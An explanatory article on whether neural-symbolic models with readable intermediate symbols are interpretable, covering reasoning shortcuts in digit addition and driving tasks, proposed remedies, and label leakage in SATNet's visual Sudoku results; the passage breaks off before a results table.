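# Are neural-symbolic models with readable intermediate symbols interpretable?

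## What it means to read a model's intermediate symbols

A neural network computes with long lists of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers until the network's answers match its examples, and nobody chooses what any one number stands for, so a person who inspects a trained network finds very little that explains its answers. Ordinary code and logic programs are easier to read because a person wrote their rules using named things. Neural-symbolic models combine the two approaches. Usually the network turns a photograph or a sentence into a few named facts, and a symbolic part (a logic program, a solver, a set of rules) works out the answer from those facts.

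The standard example is adding two handwritten digits, where the input is a pair of images and the output is the sum of the digits they show. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019) presents a programming language whose logic programs can call neural networks. In this language, the task takes one rule: two images have the sum N if the first shows the digit A, the second shows the digit B, and N is A plus B. The model only has to learn which digit each image shows. This is a toy problem, but it is convenient because anyone can check the intermediate step, recognizing the digits, by looking at the images.

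The middle step in these models is a symbolic bottleneck, a stage of named symbols through which all information should pass on its way to the output. People can read these symbols, but it is harder to tell whether reading them shows how the model reached its answer.

### Three functions in a row

*Symbol Correctness in Deep Neural Networks Containing Symbolic Layers* (Bembenek and Murray, 2024) defines the common form of a neural-symbolic model as three functions applied in sequence. A neural network *f* takes the raw input and returns a list of real numbers. A translation step *g* turns those numbers into symbols, written as a string of bits. A symbolic program *p* takes the bits and computes the answer. For an input *x*, the model's output is *p*(*g*(*f*(*x*))).

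Given images of a 3 and a 5, the network might return twenty scores, one for each possible digit in each image. The translation step keeps the top-scoring digit for each image and writes the pair in bits. The program adds the two digits and returns 8.

When the program reasons with probabilities, as DeepProbLog programs do, the network can pass it a whole distribution over the digits, such as a probability of 0.7 that the digit is a 3 and 0.2 that it is an 8. The program then receives a set of decimals labeled with symbol names.

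Designers mostly train these systems end to end, meaning that all the parts learn together from final answers only. A training example consists of two images and the number 8, with no mention of 3 or 5. The reason is cost, as Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, point out: labelling every intermediate concept by hand is expensive. So the network has to find its own mapping from images to digits, guided by nothing except whether the sums come out right. That mapping, from raw input all the way to symbol, is the model's grounding. (Bembenek and Murray use "grounding function" more narrowly, for the translation step *g* alone.)

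### Right answers from wrong symbols

Suppose the network classifies both the 3 and the 5 as 4. The program adds 4 and 4 and returns 8, which is correct.

Bembenek and Murray call a model output-correct on an input if its final answer is right, and symbol-correct if the symbols it passes to the program correctly describe the input. If *o*(*x*) is the right answer and α(*x*) is the right set of symbols, output-correctness means *p*(*g*(*f*(*x*))) = *o*(*x*), and symbol-correctness means *g*(*f*(*x*)) = α(*x*). If the program is sound, right symbols guarantee a right answer. The converse fails whenever the program maps several sets of symbols to the same answer, as addition often does when, for example, nine ordered pairs of digits sum to 8.

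More training data helps with addition, because only 0 + 0 makes 0, so a pair of images with that sum determines both digits. It doesn't help with some other programs. Bembenek and Murray's example is exclusive-or, which returns 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match. A network that reads every handwritten 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 still gets every answer right, so no amount of training data that labels only the answers will reveal the error. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, describe an even simpler case, in which a model sees three images and is told only that the first two digits must sum to the third. It can satisfy that rule every time by reading every image as 0. A wrong grounding that still yields right answers under the given rules is usually called a reasoning shortcut.

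Both kinds of correctness apply to one input at a time, so a model has a rate of each, and the two rates can differ. Symbol-correctness also assumes that somebody knows the right symbols, which is a safe assumption for digits but becomes less safe as the concepts get vaguer.

### What designers hope to gain

Researchers have long made strong claims about how interpretable these models are. Yi, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Neural-Symbolic VQA*, built a system that answers questions about pictures by writing a small program and running it on a list of detected objects. They said the program offers "full transparency to the reasoning process". Fredrikson, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Modulo Theories*, put a logic solver inside a network as a layer and reported that the network learns representations "consistent with symbolic knowledge, and thus naturally interpretable".

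The inference marked by "thus" is doubtful, because reading a 3 and a 5 as 4 and 4 is consistent with the knowledge that the two digits sum to 8. Bembenek and Murray raise this objection against a related argument for the same solver layer, which holds that the network must encode the digits correctly to infer correctly. That is not true in general. Marra and colleagues, who are more guarded, regard neural-symbolic models as typically interpretable by design if the symbolic reasoning stays of bounded complexity and the symbols mean the same thing in the network and the program. Most of the difficulty is in meeting the second condition. Yi and colleagues did ask that an interpretable model produce the right program as well as the right answer.

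One practical hope behind the claim is that readable symbols will help people trace errors. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that wrongly answers "rubber" when asked what a green cylinder is made of. Anyone who checks the intermediate symbols will find the cylinder already listed as rubber, and can tell that the error came from perception rather than reasoning.

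Readable symbols also let a person correct the model while it runs. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, train classifiers that first predict concepts chosen by people and then predict the answer from those concepts. A radiologist grading arthritis might notice that the model has labelled an x-ray artefact as a bone spur. She can then set the bone spur concept to "absent", and the model recomputes the grade.

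Designers also hope to prove properties of these models. For example, if *a* + *b* = *c* and no digit is negative, then *c* is at least as large as either *a* or *b*. This theorem holds for the handwritten digits on the page if the model is symbol-correct. Otherwise, Bembenek and Murray observe, it holds only for the digits the network predicted. This is a serious restriction for a self-driving car, where a proof that the car always stops for pedestrians would cover only the pedestrians the network detects.

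Finally, correct symbols can be reused. Replacing the addition rule with subtraction lets an adder that maps each digit to the correct symbol subtract without further training. A model that maps a 3 and a 5 to 4 and 4 would answer 0 instead of −2.

### Four questions inside one claim

"Interpretable" here bundles together several claims that can come apart. As questions, they are:

1. Do the symbols describe the input?
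2. Does only their stated meaning pass through?
3. Is the stated rule the one that the model computes?
4. Does changing a symbol change the output as the rule predicts?

Symbols are grounded if they describe what is in the input. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. Its network might turn on the red-light symbol whenever either is present. The car would then stop whenever it should, but its symbols would indicate a red light even when there is only a pedestrian. This error becomes dangerous under a different rule, which lets the car proceed in an emergency as long as no pedestrian is present. With only a pedestrian ahead, the network would turn on the red-light symbol but not the pedestrian symbol, and the car would drive towards the person.

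A "symbol" inside a model is often a score, which can carry information beyond the symbol's stated meaning. This can happen even in Koh and colleagues' design, where the answer depends on the input only through the concepts. Suppose scores of 0.91 and 0.94 both print as "bone spur: present". Training could teach the network to use the difference between them to signal something else, such as which machine took the x-ray, and teach the next stage to use that signal. Information that travels through a symbol's numerical value but outside its stated meaning is called leakage. It undermines one of the three aims that *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) lists for such models, that one can predict the target from the concepts alone. With leakage, the prediction may succeed because of information that the concepts' names don't describe.

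Whether the model computes the stated rule is a question of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model does. Faithfulness is defined here as a degree because Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, that an all-or-nothing standard may be impossible for any explanation to meet in practice. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, where the explanation's internal steps match the model's own.

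A rule can be readable without being used to produce the model's answer. One popular method, the Semantic Loss, turns a logical rule into a training penalty, so that the network learns to avoid answers that break the rule. Marconato and colleagues note that the rule plays no role once training ends. Printing it next to an answer would then describe what the training aimed at. In *Towards Explainable Neural-Symbolic Visual Reasoning*, Bennetot, Laurent and colleagues (2019) make a similar criticism of designs in which an outside knowledge base explains a network's answers. The explanation gives what the network should have learned, which may differ from what it did learn.

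Answering the last question requires an intervention, which means editing an intermediate symbol and recomputing the output. Koh and colleagues stress that the edit changes a value inside the model. It shows how the model's grade would change if the x-ray were read differently, not whether treating a patient's swelling would help the knee. A network that predicts the concepts and the answer in parallel from the same image fails this test, because editing a concept does not change the answer. If the answer depends on both the concepts and the image directly, the edit has some effect, but the image can still affect the answer without going through the concepts.

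*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), which uses a written caption as the bottleneck, counts predictable change after an edit as a key advantage of bottleneck models. Which change is predictable depends on the rule that connects the symbols to the output. If the rule is to stop for a pedestrian or a red light, and both are present, deleting the red light should not change the output. An output that exactly matches the rule after an edit is stronger evidence of interpretability than an average gain in accuracy from supplying correct concepts.

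No single test settles all four questions, as the adder that reads 3 and 5 as 4 and 4 shows. Its program does add, and if the first 4 is changed to a 3, it correctly returns 7. It passes the tests of rule and intervention although its symbols are false, so passing the intervention test is no evidence about grounding. That requires a separate comparison of the symbols with the input, and Koh and colleagues tie the validity of interventions to how well the predicted concepts match the true ones. The network that predicts concepts and answer side by side has the opposite fault, since it can predict every concept correctly and use none of them. A leaky model is the hardest to detect, because its labels can be accurate and its output can change in the right direction after an edit while part of the answer still depends on decimals that nobody reads.

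Even if a model passed all four tests, we could read its computation only from the symbols onward. Marra and colleagues say that explanations based on the symbols are faithful to the symbolic computation but don't show how the network classified an input as a 3.

### Where the symbols come from

How these questions apply depends on where the symbols came from. In the systems described so far, the designer built them into the architecture. Yang (2026) emphasizes this approach in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*. He wants models whose intermediate checkpoints have meaning natively, without outside tools to recover it, and he describes symbolic representations as understandable by construction. This seems right for the program that operates on the symbols. If the program runs every time the model answers, the stated rule is the rule the model computes, at least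 from the symbols onward. But Yang also says that an opaque computation, such as a neural network, fills in the values at each checkpoint, so what a symbol responds to depends on training, whatever the designer named it. The doubts about built-in symbols are mainly about grounding and leakage.

Another approach is to train a network and then extract rules from it. A network that has learned to answer queries about family relations might yield the rule that a parent's brother is an uncle. Bennetot and colleagues favour extraction over rules supplied from outside because they believe it gives the most faithful account of how the network works. The names in such a rule may pose no problem, because "parent" and "brother" can come straight from the data. But the rule's faithfulness is open to doubt, because a short rule may leave out much of what the trained weights compute.

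In the remaining case, the model is an ordinary network with no symbolic stage, and a separate tool decodes one of its internal vectors into a digit, a formula or a program. Successful decoding shows that the vector contains this information, but not that the model uses the vector as that symbol. If the model does not, the tool has only given a symbolic name to something that works in some other way. Koh and colleagues add that such after-the-fact methods do not allow straightforward interventions on concepts. A researcher can still try to alter the vector so that the tool decodes a different symbol, and then check whether the model's answer changes to match.

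## Digit addition with correct sums and wrong digits

In digit addition, the designer writes the addition rule and training never changes it, so any wrong digit must come from the network that reads the images. Whether that network learns to read digits correctly depends on how it learns from each sum and which sums are in the training set.

### How a sum trains a digit reader

DeepProbLog applies one network to each of two images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For each image the network returns ten probabilities, one per digit. Let *p*₁(*a*) be the probability that the first image shows the digit *a*, and *p*₂(*b*) the probability that the second shows *b*. The program computes the probability of a sum *y* by adding up every pair of digits that produces it:

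*P*(*y*) = Σ *p*₁(*a*) · *p*₂(*b*), over all pairs with *a* + *b* = *y*

The probability of a sum of 8 has nine terms, one for each digit pair from 0 and 8 to 8 and 0. Training raises the probability of the correct sum, *y*, by lowering the loss −log *P*(*y*). Marconato and colleagues give the general version, which sums over every combination of symbols that the rules allow with the label. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of symbols, so DeepProbLog first compiles the rules into a circuit that reuses repeated parts of the calculation.

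Because the calculation consists of additions and multiplications, the usual calculus of neural network training works through it. Define *q*(*a*) as the share of *P*(*y*) that comes from the pair whose first digit is *a*:

*q*(*a*) = *p*₁(*a*) · *p*₂(*y* − *a*) / *P*(*y*)

Here *q*(*a*) is the probability that the first digit is *a*, given the network's current probabilities and the known sum. If the network converts raw scores into its ten probabilities with the standard softmax, the derivative of the loss with respect to the score for *a* is *p*₁(*a*) − *q*(*a*). Each training step therefore pushes *p*₁ towards *q*.

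The calculation of *q* doesn't use the true digit. Suppose the images show a 3 and a 5. For the first image, the network gives probability 0.5 to 3 and 0.5 to 4. For the second, it gives 0.4 to 5 and 0.6 to 4. The correct pair contributes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to the probability of 8, while 4 and 4 contribute 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. So *q*(4) is 0.6 for the first image, and the training step makes the network more likely to call a 3 a 4. Once it does, training also favours 4 for the second image. If this were the only training example, the network would settle on 4 + 4. Whether other sums involving the same digits can correct this depends on which sums are in the training set.

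Related systems use the label differently. Logic Tensor Networks replace probabilities with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. Abductive Learning looks among the digit pairs with the right sum for the one closest to the network's current guess, then trains the network on that pair as if a person had labeled the images. But once a network is certain of its digits, all these systems compute the same sum from them, so a misreading made with certainty that fits the training sums in one system also fits them in the others.

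### Whether a correct sum needs correct digits

Wang and colleagues (2023) argued that a solver layer forces its network to read digits correctly, and called their visual adder interpretable on that basis. Bembenek and Murray quote the first step of the argument, that to infer correctly "the neural network must learn to encode MNIST digits in their correct bitvector representation" (a bitvector is a string of 0s and 1s, here standing for a number). If "correct" means that the symbols match the digits on the page, this is false for a single pair of images, because a network that reads a 3 and a 5 as 4 and 4 also gets the correct sum of 8. It may still be true over a whole training set, depending on the rule and the data.

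For exclusive-or, correct outputs cannot guarantee correct symbols, whatever the data, because flipping both bits never changes the output: (1 − *a*) ⊕ (1 − *b*) = *a* ⊕ *b*. Bembenek and Murray conclude that for some rules, knowing only the correct answers is not enough to be certain that a model's symbols are correct. A better network, another training algorithm or perfect accuracy would make no difference.

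Their result assumes that no information about the symbols leaks into training. It does not cover a network already trained on labelled digits, and a training set-up can break the assumption without its designers noticing. They also call exclusive-or an extreme example, and expect a closer link between right answers and right symbols under many other rules. Addition is one of those rules, though the strength of the link depends on the sums.

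### Six ways to read four sums

Suppose a designer trains a model on many images of just four sums: 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8. One network reads each digit separately. If it reads a 0 as *t*, it must read a 6 as 6 − *t* to get 0 + 6 right. It must then read a 4 as 4 + *t* because 4 + 6 = 10, an 8 as 8 − *t* because 4 + 8 = 12, and a 2 as 2 + *t* because 2 + 8 = 10. Every reading has to be a digit, and 4 + *t* reaches 9 when *t* is 5, so *t* can be any digit from 0 to 5.

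| *t* | Reading of 0 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 4 | Reading of 6 | Reading of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 1 | 3 |

Six groundings fit all four sums. Only the one with *t* = 0 is correct, and under the other five the network misreads every digit it is given. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) uses a smaller version of this problem, in which a model reads 0 + 6 as 3 + 3 and 2 + 8 as 5 + 5, as in the row for *t* = 3.

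Adding 4 + 4 = 8 to the training set removes five of the six groundings, leaving only the correct one, because 2(4 + *t*) = 8 only if *t* = 0. Adding 0 + 8 = 8 removes none, because *t* + (8 − *t*) is 8 for every *t*, and the same is true of 2 + 6. More data may therefore not help, and even a thousand more images of 0 + 8 would leave all six groundings in place.

The argument from 4 + 4 works for every digit if the training set contains every pair, because it then includes 0 + 0 = 0, 1 + 1 = 2 and so on up to 9 + 9 = 18. A network that reads each digit separately has to read both halves of a double the same way, so the sum of each double determines how the network reads that digit. Marconato and colleagues report a more general theorem by Kaifu Wang, Efi Tsamoura and Dan Roth. When a single network reads *k* inputs separately, whether correct answers determine the symbols depends on whether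 the rule gives different answers for *k* copies of one symbol and *k* copies of another. Addition meets this condition, but exclusive-or doesn't, because 0 ⊕ 0 and 1 ⊕ 1 are both 0.

Where the condition holds, the theorem bounds the error rate on symbols to the order of the *k*th root of the error rate on answers. For two digits this is the square root, because a network that reads a 3 as a 4 one time in ten makes that mistake on both digits of 3 + 3 only about one time in a hundred. This is a worst case, and with all pairs in the training set a single misread digit would usually make the sum wrong. So the claim by Wang and colleagues can be true of an adder, but showing this requires an argument about the architecture and the training pairs as well as correct sums.

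The architecture matters because a network that takes in both images at once can read a 3 differently in different pairs. It might report the digits in the wrong order, or read 3 + 5 as 4 + 4 while reading 3 + 3 correctly. According to Marconato and colleagues, if *M* combinations of symbols lead to the same answer, the number of groundings that fit is multiplied by *M* to the power *M*. For all hundred pairs of digits, that gives more than 10⁷⁸ groundings with perfect sums, only one of which is correct. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) mentions only changes of order, which is right if each predicted digit depends on just one of the images.

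### Defining and counting shortcuts

The formal definition compares the true symbols with the reported ones. Let *g* be the true symbols in an input, α(*g*) the symbols the network reports for them, and β the rules that turn symbols into an answer. A perfect reader has α(*g*) = *g*. In the version of the definition that Marconato and colleagues give for networks that are certain of their symbols, a map α is a reasoning shortcut if it differs from the perfect reader, the network is able to learn it, and

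β(α(*g*)) = β(*g*) for every *g* in the training data.

The number of shortcuts is the number of learnable maps that satisfy this equation, minus one for the map that reads every digit correctly. In the four-sum example, five digits with ten possible readings each give 100,000 maps. Six of these satisfy the equation, so there are five shortcuts.

A map that fails only on combinations absent from training can also count as a shortcut. A network can split its probability evenly between two groundings. In DeepProbLog and other systems built on probabilistic logic, every such split is a mixture of definite groundings, so a count of zero shortcuts among definite groundings rules out mixed shortcuts too. This does not hold for some kinds of fuzzy logic.

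Shortcuts exist when the rules allow the right answer from wrong symbols and the network is flexible enough to learn the wrong mapping. Marconato and colleagues identify four factors that a designer can vary: the rules, the training data, the mappings the network can learn, and the training objective, which may penalize some mappings even though their answers are right. For example, suppose the symbols are two bits, *C*₁ and *C*₂. If the answer is 2*C*₁ + *C*₂, the four combinations give 0, 1, 2 and 3, so a model that gets every answer right must have the right bits. If the answer is "*C*₁ or *C*₂", three of the four combinations give the same answer, so a model can confuse them and still answer correctly.

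For exclusive-or on two bits, a network that reads both bits together can map the inputs to intermediate bits in 16 ways that always give the correct answer, but 15 of these maps get some of the intermediate bits wrong. If the network reads the bits separately, the only wrong map that still gives correct answers flips both bits.

Bortolotti and colleagues automate this kind of count, without training a model, in a tool called countrss, which turns the equation into a logical formula and uses a solver to count its solutions. On three bits, with every combination in the training data, the tool finds 6 maps for "and" and 24 for exclusive-or. These totals evidently include the correct map, since there are six ways to order three bits, including the correct order. With a single training example, the figure for exclusive-or rises to 192. The count bounds what a network could learn, but predicting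 what a particular network will learn takes an experiment.

### Pedestrians and red lights

The self-driving car whose red-light symbol also comes on for pedestrians has learned a shortcut of this kind. Its rule is to stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian, and swapping the two symbols doesn't change the result, just as flipping both bits doesn't change the result of an exclusive-or. Even a training set with every combination of lights and pedestrians would therefore not distinguish the two symbols.

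The stop label also gives very little information about the scene. In a version with three symbols, for a green light, a red light and a pedestrian, the car may go only if there is a green light, no red light and no pedestrian. Of the eight combinations, one means go and seven mean stop. A network that reads the whole scene at once therefore has 7⁷ = 823,543 groundings with perfect driving decisions, by the *M* to the power *M* rule.

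Researchers study this on BDD-OIA, a dataset of real dashcam images with four possible actions and 21 yes-or-no concepts about traffic lights, signs, obstacles and the like. Bortolotti and colleagues report that it has 16,082 training images. People have labelled the concepts, so researchers can withhold those labels during training and use them afterwards to check the symbols.

BDD-OIA does not easily allow controlled changes of circumstances, so Bortolotti and colleagues built SDD-OIA, a synthetic counterpart that renders traffic scenes to specification. In one test, they change the rule after training so that the vehicle becomes an ambulance and may cross a red light in an emergency.

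### What trained models do

SDD-OIA belongs to rsbench, a benchmark suite that Bortolotti and colleagues assembled from tasks known to allow shortcuts. They trained DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks on SDD-OIA and two other tasks from the suite, with labels for the answers only. In one, the model adds two digits that are both even or both odd. In the other, Kand-Logic, it decides whether images of coloured shapes follow the same pattern. The scores below are F1 scores averaged over ten runs. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines how often a model is right when it reports a class with what share of the true cases of that class it finds.

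| Task | System | F1 for answers | F1 for symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even or odd digit sums | DeepProbLog | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Even or odd digit sums | Logic Tensor Networks | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| Kand-Logic | DeepProbLog | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Kand-Logic | Logic Tensor Networks | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| SDD-OIA | DeepProbLog | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| SDD-OIA | Logic Tensor Networks | 0.82 | 0.46 |

DeepProbLog gets nearly all the sums right, but its digit readings score below the roughly 0.1 expected from random guessing. In the four-sum example, every wrong grounding misreads all the digits, which suggests why this can happen. Bortolotti and colleagues also found that DeepProbLog used only about half of the available digits, which means it merged different handwritten digits into one symbol.

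In the ambulance test DeepProbLog's F1 for answers fell from 0.80 to 0.62, and that of Logic Tensor Networks from 0.82 to 0.72.

These tasks were chosen because they have shortcuts, so the scores don't show how common the problem is elsewhere. Marconato and colleagues say it is hard to tell how often it occurs in real applications, though they list many published cases in which models trained in the standard way had it. They also point out that the problem doesn't matter to someone who wants only accurate answers to the original task, though it does harm interpretation and reuse.

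### Labels and prototypes

The direct remedy is to label some of the symbols. In the four-sum example, labelled images of 0 would be enough, because they fix *t* and the sums then fix the other four digits.

Labels help less when the network reads a whole scene at once. It can fit the labels on the annotated combinations and still misread the rest, so in the worst case people would have to annotate every combination. Large pretrained models could supply labels more cheaply, but Marconato and colleagues warn that these models get even basic concepts wrong, so their labels would add errors to the training.

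Andolfi and Giunchiglia use prototypes to get more out of each label. Their network turns each image into a vector, and a concept's prototype is the average of the vectors of its few labelled images. The probability that a new image shows the concept then depends on the distance between the image's vector and each prototype. The network still trains on the rules, but to read a 0 as a 5 it would have to place its images of 0 closer to the labelled 5 than to the labelled 0. In an ordinary network, a label on one image does not directly constrain how the network reads similar unlabelled images.

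With one labelled example per concept, Andolfi and Giunchiglia raised DeepProbLog's F1 for concepts from 4% to 96% on the even-or-odd digit sums, and from 25% to 94% on Kand-Logic. For tasks like these, that nearly solves the problem with very little labelling. The method assumes that the vectors for images of the same concept cluster around the same prototype, which suits handwritten digits and coloured shapes better than a concept like "obstacle on the road". Andolfi and Giunchiglia also report significant improvements on BDD-OIA, but the August 2026 revision of the review by Marconato and colleagues lists prototypes among the methods that fail to prevent all shortcuts there.

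### Other tasks and other objectives

A designer can also train the same digit reader on several tasks at once, so that a grounding has to satisfy all of them. Whether this rules out the wrong digits depends on the tasks. Suppose the four-sum model must also report whether the first digit is larger than the second. The correct answer is "no" for all four pairs, and *t* = 1 still gives that answer, because it turns the pairs into 1 and 5, 3 and 7, 5 and 5, and 5 and 7. If the model must report the product instead, 0 × 6 = 0 requires *t*(6 − *t*) = 0, and only *t* = 0 is left. Marconato and colleagues find the same difference between comparison and multiplication in their own example. Each added task needs another set of labels, and it may not be obvious which natural task would remove the shortcuts.

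Reconstruction needs no extra labels. The designer adds a second network, a decoder, that redraws the input from the symbols, and training penalizes bad copies. If the model reads both a 4 and a 6 as 5, the decoder receives the same symbol for both and cannot reliably draw the right one. In the four-sum example, this penalizes every grounding from *t* = 1 to *t* = 4, because each merges at least two digits. It does not penalize *t* = 5, which gives each digit a different wrong symbol, because the decoder can learn, for example, to draw a 0 whenever it receives a 5.

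A person could repair *t* = 5 afterwards by comparing some readings with the images and renaming the symbols. Renaming can't separate digits that the model has merged, so it works best with a method like reconstruction. Both methods depend on symbols that correspond to distinct visual features. Redrawing a street scene from a list of yes-or-no concepts is much harder than redrawing a digit, and Marconato and colleagues consider reconstruction impractical for complex real images.

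### Added constraints

Sometimes a designer can break the symmetry by adding a rule. In the driving task, the designer could add that a traffic light is never red and green at once. A model that calls a pedestrian a red light would then violate the rule whenever a pedestrian appears next to a green light, provided the training data contain such scenes. There is no sensible rule to add for addition, because the addition rule is already complete and correct.

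Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, 2026) give a way to check before training whether a set of constraints allows only the intended grounding. They treat each kind of image as an unknown, each symbol as a possible value and each training sum as a constraint, then have a logic solver search for every solution. If it finds more than one, a repair procedure adds constraints until only the intended one is left, in at most as many steps as there were wrong solutions.

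One example from Takemura and colleagues has four kinds of image, showing 0, 1, 2 and 3. The readings of 0 and 3 must sum to 3, and so must those of 1 and 2. Eight groundings fit if no two kinds of image share a reading. Adding the constraint that the image of a 1 means 1 leaves two of these. (Takemura and colleagues say four, which is the number if images may share a reading.) But this added constraint is in effect a concept label. The method identifies which labels are worth collecting, and in favourable cases the number needed grows only logarithmically.

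By default, their analysis considers only groundings that give every kind of image a different symbol, which can hide shortcuts. Another task they discuss uses the digits 0 to 4 and the sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. If each digit must be read as a different symbol, only the correct grounding fits. Otherwise, a network can read 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3, and still get 5 and 6 for the last two sums. The checking algorithm can include groundings that reuse a symbol, and users should make sure that it does.

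Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether a problem is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete and that finding the smallest repair is NP-hard, so no known method can do either quickly on all large problems.

There is little evidence that any of these remedies works on real driving images. Marconato and colleagues' review lists ten strategies and reports that four of them, including concept labels and prototypes, fail to prevent all shortcuts on the driving dataset BDD-OIA. It lists the other six as untested there. Most of the successes are on digits and simple shapes.

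### Models that show their doubt

If some shortcuts remain, a model could at least have low confidence in the affected symbols, but DeepProbLog models tend to be very confident in them. This is partly because the network predicts each digit independently. Suppose a model trained on the four sums sees 0 and 6. A well-calibrated model would give probability one half to 0 and 6 (*t* = 0) and one half to 5 and 1 (*t* = 5). But if the network splits each digit's probability evenly, the program multiplies the probabilities and also gives a quarter to 0 and 1 and a quarter to 5 and 6. Training penalizes those two pairs because they sum to 1 and 11 instead of 6. The model therefore gets a better score by putting all its probability on one grounding, even if that grounding is wrong.

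A method called bears (2024) avoids this by training several networks and averaging their outputs. An extra term in the loss encourages the networks to learn different groundings. In the driving task, one network might label pedestrians as red lights and another might label red lights as pedestrians, while both give green lights the same label. The average is then uncertain only about pedestrians and red lights. Marconato and colleagues report that five to ten networks are enough in practice. Agreement between networks is weaker evidence than disagreement, because they may all have learned the same shortcut.

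NeSyDM (2026) needs only one model, a diffusion model that starts with every symbol hidden and fills them in over several steps, so later symbols can depend on earlier ones. Marconato and colleagues say it matches or improves on bears in how well its confidence tracks its accuracy and in how accurate its concepts are under changed conditions. Neither method removes a shortcut by itself, but a person can use the model's uncertainty to decide which symbols to label next. In experiments with bears, labelling the most uncertain concepts dealt with shortcuts using fewer labels than standard ways of choosing what to label.

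## Visual Sudoku and the labels that leaked into training

In digit addition, the designer supplies the rule and the network learns only the symbols. In *SATNet*, Wang, Donti and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the rule as well. (This is a different group from the Wang and colleagues who built the visual adder.) Their main test was Sudoku, in which the player completes a partly filled 9 × 9 grid so that every row, every column and each of the nine 3 × 3 boxes contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. In visual Sudoku, the given digits are MNIST images, and an image of a 0 marks an empty cell. The model starts without the rules and learns from solved puzzles.

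### A solver with adjustable rules

SATNet is a network layer that represents a puzzle with true-or-false variables, such as "cell 1 holds a 5". A Sudoku board needs 81 × 9 = 729 of them. The rules are written as clauses, which are lists of alternatives, and at least one alternative in each clause must be true. For example, the rule that cells 1 and 2 can't both hold a 5 becomes "cell 1 does not hold a 5, or cell 2 does not hold a 5". MAXSAT is the problem of setting every variable to true or false to satisfy as many clauses as possible. A matrix *S* stores the clauses, with one row per clause and one column per variable. An entry is 1 if the clause contains the variable, −1 if it contains the variable's negation, and 0 otherwise.

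Gradient training needs quantities that change smoothly, so Wang and colleagues replace each variable with a vector *v* of length 1 and compare it with a fixed "truth" vector. A vector that points the same way as the truth vector means "true", one that points the opposite way means "false", and directions in between give probabilities. The layer looks for the vectors that minimize

Σ *c*ᵢⱼ (*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ), over all pairs *i*, *j*, where *C* = *S*ᵀ*S*

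The truth vector counts as one of the variables, and its column in *S* contains only −1, so the clause about the two 5s has three entries of −1. Ignoring a scaling factor, each of the three pairs then has a weight of 1. If both cells hold a 5, all three vectors coincide and the sum is 3. In the other three cases the sum is −1, so minimizing it avoids exactly the case that the rule forbids.

To solve a puzzle, the layer fixes the vectors for the given cells. It then turns each of the other vectors to point away from a weighted sum of the rest, and repeats this until they stop changing. Because Wang and colleagues worked out how the solution changes when *S* changes, training can adjust *S* like any other network weights, and its entries can then be any real numbers. For Sudoku, they gave *S* 600 rows and added 300 auxiliary variables, which have no assigned meaning and serve as working memory.

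### What SATNet appeared to learn

With the digits given as symbols, SATNet trained on 9,000 puzzles and solved 98.3% of 1,000 new ones. Wang and colleagues then shuffled the variables the same way in every puzzle and got 98.3% again, which they took as evidence that the layer "truly learns the rules of the game". But the layer receives a list of bits with no information about which cells are neighbours, so shuffling the list gives it an equivalent problem, which more or less guaranteed the same result.

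For visual Sudoku, a convolutional network turns each picture into digit probabilities, and the SATNet layer completes the board. Trained together, the two parts solved 63.2% of the test boards, while a purely convolutional model solved none. Boards had 36.2 given digits on average, and a classifier with 99.2% accuracy per digit would read them all correctly on only about 75% of boards. Wang and colleagues therefore treated 75% as the best possible score. They concluded that the model had learned the rules directly from pictures. If so, it had learned both to read digits and to solve Sudoku from solved boards alone.

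### Digit labels in the loss

Chang, Flokas and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem*, found a flaw in the published code. Each training example pairs a picture of a puzzle with the completed board, and the completed board includes the given cells. The loss added up the errors over all of them:

*L* = Σ BCE(*z*ᵢ, *l*ᵢ) over the input cells + Σ BCE(*z*ₒ, *l*ₒ) over the output cells

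Here *z* is the model's value for a variable, *l* is the correct value, and BCE is binary cross-entropy, a standard penalty for assigning a low probability to the correct value. The second sum measures how well the model fills in the empty cells. In ordinary Sudoku the first sum is always zero, because the layer copies the given digits.

In visual Sudoku, the values for the given cells come from the classifier. Suppose an image shows a 3 and the classifier gives 3 a probability of 0.1. The first sum penalizes this directly, so training pushes the classifier towards 3 even if the solver has learned nothing. This is ordinary supervised training on labelled digits. The 9,000 boards, with about 36 given digits each, supplied labels for roughly 326,000 cells.

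This fault is label leakage, which means that a model is trained with labels it was supposed to do without. It concerns how the model learned its symbols, whereas leakage through a symbol's numerical value concerns what information the learned symbols carry.

Chang and colleagues removed the given cells from the loss and ran both versions with ten random seeds, that is, from ten different random starting points. These are the average shares of test boards solved:

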